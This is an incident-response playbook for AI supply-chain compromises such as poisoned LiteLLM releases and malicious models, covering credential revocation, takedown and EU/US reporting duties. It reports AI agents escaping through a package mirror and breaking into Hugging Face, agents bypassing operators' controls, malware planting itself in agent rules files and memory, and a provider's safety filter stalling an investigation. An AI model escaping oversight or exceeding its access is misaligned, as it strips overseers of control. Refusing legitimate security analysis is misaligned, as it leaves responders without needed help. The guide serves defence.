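| A GitHub owner's token | Remove the user from the organisation | SSH keys attached to individual repositories |
| Trusted publishing | Delete the publisher's registration at the registry | Releases the attacker has already uploaded |
| The gateway's master key | Replace it and restart the gateway | Accounts and virtual keys the attacker created with it |
| A provider key | Revoke it in the provider's console | Other keys, if the stolen one had administrator rights |
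| A model hub token | Revoke it on the hub | Models the attacker has already changed |
| A cloud role | Remove its permissions | Users and access keys the attacker added |

The cloud engineer copies logs to a separate account where nobody who works on the company's code can delete them. The logs should cover package downloads, pipeline runs, changes to GitHub settings, cloud activity, gateway usage for each key, and uploads to the model hub. It is sensible to keep them for a year. The LiteLLM attacker published the malicious release 147 days after the master key leaked, and by then a company that kept 90 days of logs could not have checked whether anyone else had used the key in the summer.

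An internal mirror, a company's own copy of the public registries, provides a download log and one place to block a release. But after PyPI removes a malicious version, the mirror may keep serving it until the platform engineer deletes it there. The caches that pip and Docker keep on each machine have the same problem. The mirror also needs prompt patching and close monitoring, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a mirror.

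The AI engineer also prepares an open-weight model for reading attack logs, so that a provider's safety filter can't stall the investigation as one did at Hugging Face. The model should run on machines outside the normal network, and the engineer should test it on real logs from an old attack. Otherwise the team may find out during an incident that this model also refuses to analyze the logs, or that it can't process long ones.

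### The questions of the first hour

The incident lead starts the playbook when a credible report names an artefact in the company's inventory, without waiting for proof of theft. Williams (2026) describes a malicious release like the one in March as a credential exposure and an environment compromise rather than a package clean-up job.

The platform engineer and the IT administrator find out which hosts ran the artefact. They search the mirror's log, the SBOMs and the records of container starts, and include packages installed as dependencies. They should search a wider period than the publisher first announces, because LiteLLM's early figure of 40 minutes in March was almost two hours too short. If the malware runs whenever Python starts, any host that installed it counts as having run it.

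The cloud engineer then searches the credential graph from each of those hosts and lists everything reachable, including tokens that aren't stored in any file but that the host could have requested.

The incident lead asks whether any of the credentials could publish a package, an image or a model. If so, the platform engineer pauses all releases immediately and checks whether anything has gone out under the company's name. The answer also determines whether the company has to warn its own users.

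These answers will be incomplete after an hour. Containment can begin with the first host on the list, and it should.

### The order of containment

1. Isolate each host without starting Python, a package manager or a code editor on it. The IT administrator does this for laptops and the cloud engineer for servers.
2. Save evidence from the host. The same people do this.
3. Check for code that reacts to revocation. The platform engineer does this, with a limit of 15 minutes.
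4. Revoke credentials in order of reach, starting with owner and publishing rights. Each owner revokes their own.
5. Cancel identity tokens that cloud services have already issued. The cloud engineer does this.
6. Replace the stored secrets, working from a clean machine. Each owner replaces their own.

Isolation comes first because it stops the malware from sending more data or fetching new instructions. The ban on Python applies even to checking the installed version, since LiteLLM's October malware ran again whenever Python started. Anyone who needs to inspect the machine should use ordinary shell commands or, better, examine a copy of the disk from another computer. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM's instructions also included stopping a background process that the malware had left running. Deleting the startup files doesn't stop that process.

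Disconnecting an infected machine from the network can trigger the malware. February's npm worm, for example, contained a disabled routine for wiping a machine that lost contact with GitHub and npm. On a cloud server, the cloud engineer can avoid this by copying the disk before changing its network access. The IT administrator disconnects a laptop and then hibernates it if it supports hibernation, which stops every program and saves the contents of memory to disk. Step 3 is therefore needed only for machines that have to stay on.

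Responders should collect evidence before cleaning a system, because cleaning destroys it. At minimum, they need a copy of the disk, a list of running programs, the hash of the container image, and the package files, which the registry may already have deleted. For an AI system, CoSAI would add prompt logs and records of the tools an agent used.

Revoking by reach means starting with credentials that can create or change others. An organisation owner's token can turn off a repository's protections, so revoking a publishing token while the owner's token still works may achieve little. Every credential that leads to the company's package in the credential graph, including the gateway's master key, comes before the provider keys. If the providers have no spending limits, the AI engineer can first set a very low one, which takes a minute and can be undone.

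Identity tokens get their own step because replacing passwords doesn't affect them. Users of Microsoft's agent toolkit were told this in November. Responders often can't revoke these tokens, but they can remove permissions from the roles associated with them.

The company issues new credentials last because an attacker could steal them from a system that is still compromised. This order causes outages. For example, the gateway stops working when the AI engineer revokes its provider keys and stays down until new ones are in place. Issuing the new keys first would avoid the outage, but both sets would then work on a network where the attacker may still be active. Companies should accept the outage for any credential that the attacker probably has.

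### When to revoke without waiting

Some malware deletes files when a stolen token stops working, so step 3 comes before step 4. But the attacker can keep using the token until step 4, so the incident lead needs a rule they can apply without debate.

If the infected machine no longer exists, or is off or hibernated, there is nothing to wait for. The company should revoke at once.

If the machine has to stay on and the stolen credential can publish or belongs to an owner, the company should also revoke at once. The deletion would destroy one machine's files, most of which should be in a backup or on GitHub. The LiteLLM release in October had about 49,000 downloads in 104 minutes, so a 15-minute delay for a package that popular could mean around 7,000 more downloads of a malicious version. For a package as little used as Tensorlake's, it would mean about 18, but each of those could be to a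 build machine with its own publishing credentials.

Waiting makes sense when the machine holds something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a training run, and the credential can do little harm. The cloud engineer should copy the disk first, and the 15-minute limit still applies. If nobody has found a monitor by then, the cloud engineer shuts down the machine and the owners revoke the credential.

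### What a package playbook leaves out

A team that has handled malicious packages before will know most of the steps above but will probably be less prepared for the AI parts of the system. The AI engineer should check those while the others replace secrets.

Model hub tokens are an easy target. The malware in Microsoft's agent toolkit copied credential files for Hugging Face, pip, npm, Git and Docker, according to Help Net Security. If a stolen hub token had write access, the AI engineer has to compare every published model, including its chat template and loading code, with the company's own records. Signed model files make this comparison much faster. CoSAI published a paper on signing machine-learning files alongside its incident framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025).

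In the company's model provider accounts, the AI engineer looks for keys nobody recognises, raised spending limits, files the company didn't upload, and training jobs it didn't start.

LiteLLM told affected users to replace cloud roles, provider keys, master and virtual keys, and the gateway's database password. The AI engineer should replace the database password before adding the new provider keys, because an attacker who still has the old password can read the new keys as soon as they are stored. The engineer should also rebuild the gateway's users and routes from the company's own configuration files, because a restored database would bring back any account or route that the attacker had added.

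Agent settings and memory can keep an attack going after every machine is clean. In every branch, the AI engineer compares rules files, skills and MCP settings with the last trusted version, because the Tensorlake malware wrote itself into repositories that colleagues would later open. Memory is harder to check because a false entry is ordinary text that no scanner flags. If the company has dated copies of the agent's memory, the simplest fix is to restore one from before the compromise and lose a few days' notes. Without such copies, it has to read the entries or clear them all.

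Cached models stay on disk after a hub removes them. If the incident began with a malicious model, the IT administrator and the cloud engineer have to delete it from laptops and servers, including copies under other names, such as those made for Ollama.

The AI engineer needs to decide whether to keep fine-tuned copies of a compromised model. If the original was dangerous only because loading it ran code, the copies are probably safe to keep, although the machine that made them is not safe. If someone may have changed the original's weights, every model trained from them is suspect. CoSAI recommends recreating or retraining models from trusted baselines and testing them before they return to service. This can be expensive, but a company may be able to avoid it if it recorded the base model's hash before training, because a matching hash rules out tampering after that point.

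Transcripts of agent sessions are often the best evidence in an AI company. They can show which package an agent installed and which files it read, and therefore which credentials were exposed. The transcripts can also leak credentials themselves. The logging bug that LiteLLM reported in March could put customers' authorisation headers into spending logs and traces, the step-by-step records that many companies send to an outside monitoring service. Anyone with access to that service could have read the keys. During an incident, the cloud engineer should copy the transcripts to restricted storage and search them for credentials. Any that are still live should go on the revocation list. Investigators shouldn't paste transcripts into a hosted chatbot, and the company should delete the parts it no longer needs once the case is closed.

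### Trusting a release again

A machine can go back into service after a rebuild from a clean base. Cleaning it in place is faster but less certain.

It is harder to decide when to install new versions from a publisher that has just shipped malware. The platform engineer could reasonably ask for all of the following:

- The publisher has explained how the attacker got in and how each later step worked.
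- The publisher has revoked everything the attacker could have reached, including credentials with no sign of misuse.
- The new version's build records name the expected source repository and workflow.
- The version has been public for several days without a credible report of malware.
- If the publisher changed its signing key, a second source confirms the new one.

LiteLLM met the first condition on 23 October and replaced its image signing key the same day. But it did not report that GitHub showed the change as verified, or add the new key's fingerprint to its incident post, until 30 October. Before that, a cautious user had little way to tell whether the new key was genuine or planted by an attacker with access to the repository. The company in this example would have stayed on version 1.106.2, the last clean version, until the end of the month.

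Staying on an old version is also risky if attackers are exploiting a serious flaw in it. In that case, the gateway can run behind stricter network rules for a few days, or the platform engineer can install the new version early on one isolated server and watch what it connects to.

If the attacker could have published releases as the company, the platform engineer also rebuilds every version released since the first host was infected and compares each build with the version customers can download. Checking only the source code can miss a compromise, as it would have with LiteLLM 1.107.0, whose public source was clean.

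The incident lead closes the incident when every credential on the list has a revocation time and someone has confirmed that it no longer works. The cloud engineer keeps an alert on the revoked credentials for some months. Further attempts to use them show that the thief still has the data and may be trying other credentials.

### The playbook against LiteLLM 1.107.0

Suppose the company had this playbook on 21 October 2026, but its mirror didn't yet delay new releases. Minute 0 is 11:39 UTC, when the malicious version appeared on PyPI.

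| Minute | Elsewhere | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The release appears on PyPI | |
| 7 | The malicious Docker images appear | |
| 25 | | A build job installs LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
| 40 | | The gateway restarts and fetches the image tagged "main-stable" |
| 60 | | A coding agent installs LiteLLM on a developer's laptop as a dependency |
| 104 | PyPI has frozen the release | |
| 122 | Socket publishes its warning | |
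| 130 | | The platform engineer reads the warning and calls the incident lead |
| 135 | | The lead declares an incident. The platform engineer blocks the version in the mirror and pauses releases |
| 140 | | The mirror's log shows the build job and the laptop. The start record shows the gateway's version |
| 145 | | The cloud engineer copies the gateway server's disk and isolates it. The IT administrator disconnects and hibernates the laptop |
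| 150 | | The platform engineer removes the developer from the GitHub organisation and deletes the publishing registration |
| 160 | | The cloud engineer removes the permissions of the build job's and gateway's cloud roles |
| 161 | The last malicious images leave Docker Hub | |
| 170 | | The AI engineer has revoked the provider keys, the gateway's master key and the hub token |
| 240 | | A new gateway server starts on version 1.106.2 with new keys |
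| About 270 | The attacker starts testing stolen Amazon credentials | |

The company finishes revoking credentials 40 minutes after it reads the warning and about 100 minutes before the attacker starts using what was stolen. The gateway is down for 95 minutes. The build machine needs no isolation because the pipeline deleted it at the end of the job, but that leaves the pipeline's logs as the only evidence of what the machine could read.

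At minute 145, Docker Hub was still serving the malicious image, so the obvious quick fix of restarting the gateway with a fresh image would have installed it again. The new server has to use an exact image version.

Small delays quickly use up the margin. A company without an inventory might need an hour to find the hosts and another to find out who can revoke what, which would delay the last revocation to minute 290. A California company that read the warning when its working day began at 9 a.m., minute 261, would have finished at about minute 301 even with a perfect playbook.

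The deadline of minute 270 is uncertain. It is based on Martin's count, which starts at the upload, and the company would have a little longer if the count started when the data left the victims. Wiz saw only the tests of Amazon credentials, so someone could have used the stolen provider keys earlier without Wiz noticing. If someone had used them at the pessimistic rate of $8,333 an hour for the 130 minutes between the gateway's restart and the last revocation, the charges would have been about $18,000, or at most $1,000 with a daily limit of that size.

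Attackers also seem to be getting faster. According to Williams, Wiz saw them move from stealing secrets to testing them in as little as 24 hours in March. If attackers in the next campaign take half as long as in October, this company would have five minutes to read the warning and act. The publishing credential was also exposed from the start, so for 125 minutes after the build job ran, the attacker could have released a malicious version of the company's package. A worm would have done so within seconds. Revocation can't prevent that, so the playbook has to be paired with preventive measures such as staged publishing and a waiting period in the mirror. In this incident, a delay of even one day would have kept the original malicious package off the build machine and the laptop. The gateway also needed a pinned image.

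### Which steps have had a test

CISA ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident, and says about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part. The exercises concentrated on cooperation, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists opportunities for sharing information, protocols for contact between companies and government, and areas for joint work. The blog post *Thoughts* praises the way CISA ran the exercise and calls for more, but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem and that organisers should ask which specific information each party lacks. The company above, for example, lacked a warning between minute 6, when security companies had spotted the release, and minute 122.

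The containment steps have been tested mainly in real attacks. LiteLLM removed almost every member from its GitHub organisation and could publish again two days later. Hugging Face used a model on its own machines to reconstruct its break-in, and Comet replaced its exposed test credentials within hours. These are single cases with no comparison group, but they show that the steps are feasible under pressure.

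The advice to isolate a machine before starting Python needs less testing because it follows from how the malware starts. The advice to look for a monitor before revoking a token is less certain. It comes from researchers who read the malware's code, and there is little public evidence about how often the deletion runs or how long a team takes to find the monitor.

A company can test most of this itself. The platform engineer publishes a harmless package on the internal mirror that only writes a marker file when Python starts, then installs it on a few hosts without telling the other owners. The incident lead announces a warning and measures how long the team takes to list every affected host and to revoke the last credential, and how many of the old credentials still work afterwards. In October the company in the example had 140 minutes between reading the warning and the attacker's first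 tests. Most of the exercise should use decoy credentials, but the team should revoke at least one real token of each type. The company should also run the exercise once on a Saturday, without notice.

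## Takedown, warning and reporting across organisations

A company can clean its own machines and revoke its credentials, but usually only the service that distributes a malicious file can remove it for everyone else. In October Anthropic could not withdraw the altered copies of its Claude Code extension, because they were in Cursor's cache.

### Who can remove what

| Service | Usual route for a report | What it can do | One time from 2026 |
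|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry (PyPI) | The "Report project as malware" button | Quarantine a project and block its publisher | 1 hour 12 minutes from the first report to LiteLLM's quarantine in March |
| Container registry (Docker Hub) | The image's owner, or the registry's abuse contact | Delete images and tags | 2 hours 33 minutes until LiteLLM's last malicious image was gone in October |
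| Model hub (Hugging Face) | The report option on the model's page | Disable repositories and accounts | Up to two days from Düzgün's public warning to the removal of all five GGUF models |
| Extension marketplace (Cursor) | The marketplace's operator | Withdraw an extension or close the store | 11 hours 8 minutes of exposure |
| Code host (GitHub) | An abuse report about a repository or account | Remove repositories and suspend accounts | Almost four months to fix the npm naming flaw that Bloom reported |
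| AI or cloud provider (OpenAI) | The customer's own console, or the provider's security team | Revoke keys and suspend accounts | Nine days from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to its warning about stolen credentials |
| National cyber agency (CISA) | An online reporting portal | Issue warnings and set deadlines for federal agencies | 12 days from the first observed attack on LiteLLM's database flaw to its listing |

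These times start from different events, so they can't be used to rank the services. GitHub's time, for example, is for repairing a design flaw, which takes longer than deleting a file.

PyPI has published the most useful figures, because they separate the time before anyone reported a release from the time it took to act. LiteLLM's malicious versions were up for 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI then took another 1 hour 12 minutes to act, which is the most that faster handling of reports could have saved. For the Telnyx package three days later, the first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine 1 hour 57 minutes after that.

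PyPI quarantined the Telnyx package automatically. It gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and when the reports carry enough weight, it quarantines the package without an administrator. The quarantine was still slower than LiteLLM's, perhaps because Telnyx was less popular and fewer people were looking at it. PyPI needs some automation because people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

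Anyone who finds a malicious release should report it to both the registry and the project, preferably to the registry first. FutureSearch reported the malicious LiteLLM releases to both in March, and the attackers closed the public issue it had opened on GitHub. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that PyPI had lifted its quarantine of the package by 20:15 UTC that day, after the malicious versions were withdrawn.

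Only the customer and the provider can act on stolen keys. SOCRadar listed 157 organisations whose OpenAI keys were stolen. A researcher with such a list could contact the organisations one by one or send the whole list to OpenAI. OpenAI could revoke the keys at once, but this would interrupt its customers' products. If criminals already have the keys, the interruption is usually less harmful than leaving the keys active.

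### Copies that survive a takedown

Düzgün's public warning of 27 November also named the copy on Ollama, which was still available after Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious models it hosted. The file was identical to three of the Hugging Face models but had a different name, so a comparison of file hashes would have found it when a search for the removed names would not.

The models gained another 379 downloads between the warning and their removal, going by 黃's final count, though some of those were probably by researchers. Other hosts could check their own models with little data transfer, because Düzgün's scanner can inspect the beginning and end of a remote file without downloading all of it.

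A hash identifies a malicious file only while the file stays the same. In January attackers used Hugging Face to distribute Android malware through a fake antivirus app, and their repository received more than 6,000 updates in less than a month, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. After that repository was removed, a new one appeared with a different name and icons but the same malicious code.

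Unit 42 found that if the owner of a Hugging Face model moves it to a new organisation and deletes the old one, someone else can register the old organisation's name. Programs that still request the model under that name may then receive that person's version.

A takedown also doesn't remove copies from company mirrors and package caches, or stop containers that are already running. Moving a tag such as "latest" back to a clean image protects new downloads, but a server that already fetched the malicious image keeps running it until someone replaces it.

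### What the shared records can describe

A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability, and its record normally gives the affected product and versions. SoylentNews' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* quotes a typical record, for CVE-2026-7482. An attacker could send an Ollama server a GGUF file that declared more data than it contained. The server would then read beyond the file into its own memory, which might hold API keys and other users' conversations. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

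That record describes Ollama before version 0.17.1, not any malicious file. Administrators need only that information, because upgrading stops every file that uses the technique. Mir2k's models exploited no flaw in the program that ran them, so there was no fixed version to upgrade to. CVE numbers have sometimes covered planted code, such as the 2024 backdoor in the Linux compression tool XZ Utils, but that code was in particular versions of a known product.

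OSV is a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, and it includes the OpenSSF's records of malicious packages. Each record lists the registry, package and versions, so a program can compare it with a lock file. This works well for releases like LiteLLM's, where PyPI refers users to advisory PYSEC-2026-2.

CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is narrower still, because it includes only flaws that have a CVE number. A company can use it to learn that its gateway needs a patch, but not that a model is malicious.

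A package's name and version are usually enough to find it, but other artefacts need more:

- **Extensions** have names and versions, but the same version can be clean in one store and malicious in another, as Claude Code 2.1.312 was. A record would need the store and the file's hash.
- **Models** would need the exact revision and the hash of every file, including the chat template. Mir2k's models were dormant until someone changed their templates.
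- **Skills** are easy to reword, which changes the hash, so a record could identify a known bad copy but not its variants.
- **Remote MCP servers** leave no fixed file to hash, so a record would need the address and the dates.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event since 11 September 2026: vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The deadlines are:

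- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
- A full notification within 72 hours.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the notification for a severe incident.

A poisoned gateway release closely fits the second kind of event. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* lists an attacker's compromise of a manufacturer's release channel as an example of a severe incident. The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a quick assessment, that the incident happened.

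LiteLLM probably had this duty in October. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, the CRA excludes open-source software that nobody monetises but covers free software that the manufacturer uses to sell other services. LiteLLM sells enterprise licences. Its staff learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October, so the early warning would have been due at about 13:00 on 22 October, the notification at about 13:00 on 24 October and the final report by about 24 November. LiteLLM corrected its explanation of the attack on 23 October, so the notification could have included the correct one.

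A warning that arrived near the 24-hour limit would have come too late to protect the stolen Amazon keys, which the attacker tested the same day. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* points out that manufacturers must also notify affected users, and that notice matters more to someone running the gateway.

Manufacturers submit reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is a web form that doesn't support automatic reporting, and a report sent to the wrong country's response team may be invalid, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A company should work out which country's team to report to before an incident. The platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet, so a researcher who finds a malicious model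 can't use it.

The CRA applies less clearly to open-weight models. It defines software as computer code, and a file of weights is only numbers, so it is unclear whether weights alone count as a product. A model that comes with its own loading code is more likely to count. Even if it does, there is no honest manufacturer to report it when the attacker published the model, as Mir2k did.

### NIS2 and the AI Act

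The NIS2 Directive applies to organisations that provide important services, such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, and mostly to medium-sized and large ones. If a hospital ran a poisoned gateway and the incident was significant, it would have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. An incident is significant if it caused, or could cause, serious disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, so the theft of a few model keys might not qualify. Each country implements NIS2 through its own law, so the details differ.

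The AI Act's main incident rule, Article 73, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights, but stealing a gateway's keys does not in itself count as a serious incident.

Sources disagree on when reporting under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act begins. In 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for reporting too. The later dates are more convincing because the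 postponed sections include the article that defines which systems are high-risk.

Under the same amendment, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly those about systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose systemic risk, already have a separate reporting duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an attacker altered such a model at its developer, the developer would probably have to report it. The small models in the November attacks fall far below this category.

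### Duties in the United States

The main US incident reporting rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is not yet in force. It will require covered companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

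Some narrower reporting duties already apply. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, cleared defence contractors must report an incident within 72 hours, and listed companies must disclose one they consider material within four business days. Other companies can report to CISA voluntarily.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Poisoned AI gateway | Poisoned open-weight model |
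|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Reporting duties in force | The manufacturer reports, if it monetises the gateway | Unclear for weights alone |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | A covered organisation running it reports a significant incident | The same |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably from December 2027 | Only if it leads to serious harm through a high-risk system | The same |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Only if the developer of such a model suffers a serious breach | The developer reports, if an attacker altered its model |
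| CIRCIA | Under White House review | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| US rules for listed companies | In force | A listed company reports, if the incident is material | The same |

### Proposals for sharing AI incident reports

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face has increased pressure for more disclosure. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies disclosed other agent breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after outside researchers had found them. The task force is considering national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

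In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government, and would cover OpenAI's July incident but not a poisoned package.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST's planned update of its incident response guidance is broader, with one part on cyberattacks and possibly another on malfunctions and misuse. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted common reporting formats and contracts that require vendors to notify customers of incidents. Companies can start adding such terms to their contracts now. The customers whose data Fireworks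 AI lost in October depended on the company to warn them promptly.

The White House has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found by AI and coordinates their repair. It deals with software flaws, so it is unclear whether it would handle a malicious model. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* raises questions about liability and confidentiality for companies that take part. The European Commission (2025) wants incident reports under the AI Act to follow the OECD's common reporting framework where possible, which would make cases easier to compare between countries.

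Industry objects to CIRCIA mainly because of its scope, cost and overlap with existing rules. CISA says it is considering these comments. Some AI companies have also hesitated to give the White House sensitive information about their security, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Legal protection for sharing is uncertain too, because the 2015 US law that shields companies when they share threat information was due to expire in December.

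Dholakia and Jaffer now assume that attackers use AI to work out a flaw from its published fix, so LiteLLM kept its October fix private for three weeks. The CRA does not prevent such a delay, because software makers must report a flaw only once there is reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. A national response team can also delay sending a report to other countries for security reasons.

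These objections are reasonable for detailed reports about a company's own weaknesses, but they hardly apply to the hash of a malicious file, which reveals nothing about its victims. Under most of the proposals, reports would go to governments, and none of the proposals would have removed the copy on Ollama. Ollama could have removed it within minutes of Hugging Face's takedown if model hubs had shared a list of hashes and checked it automatically.
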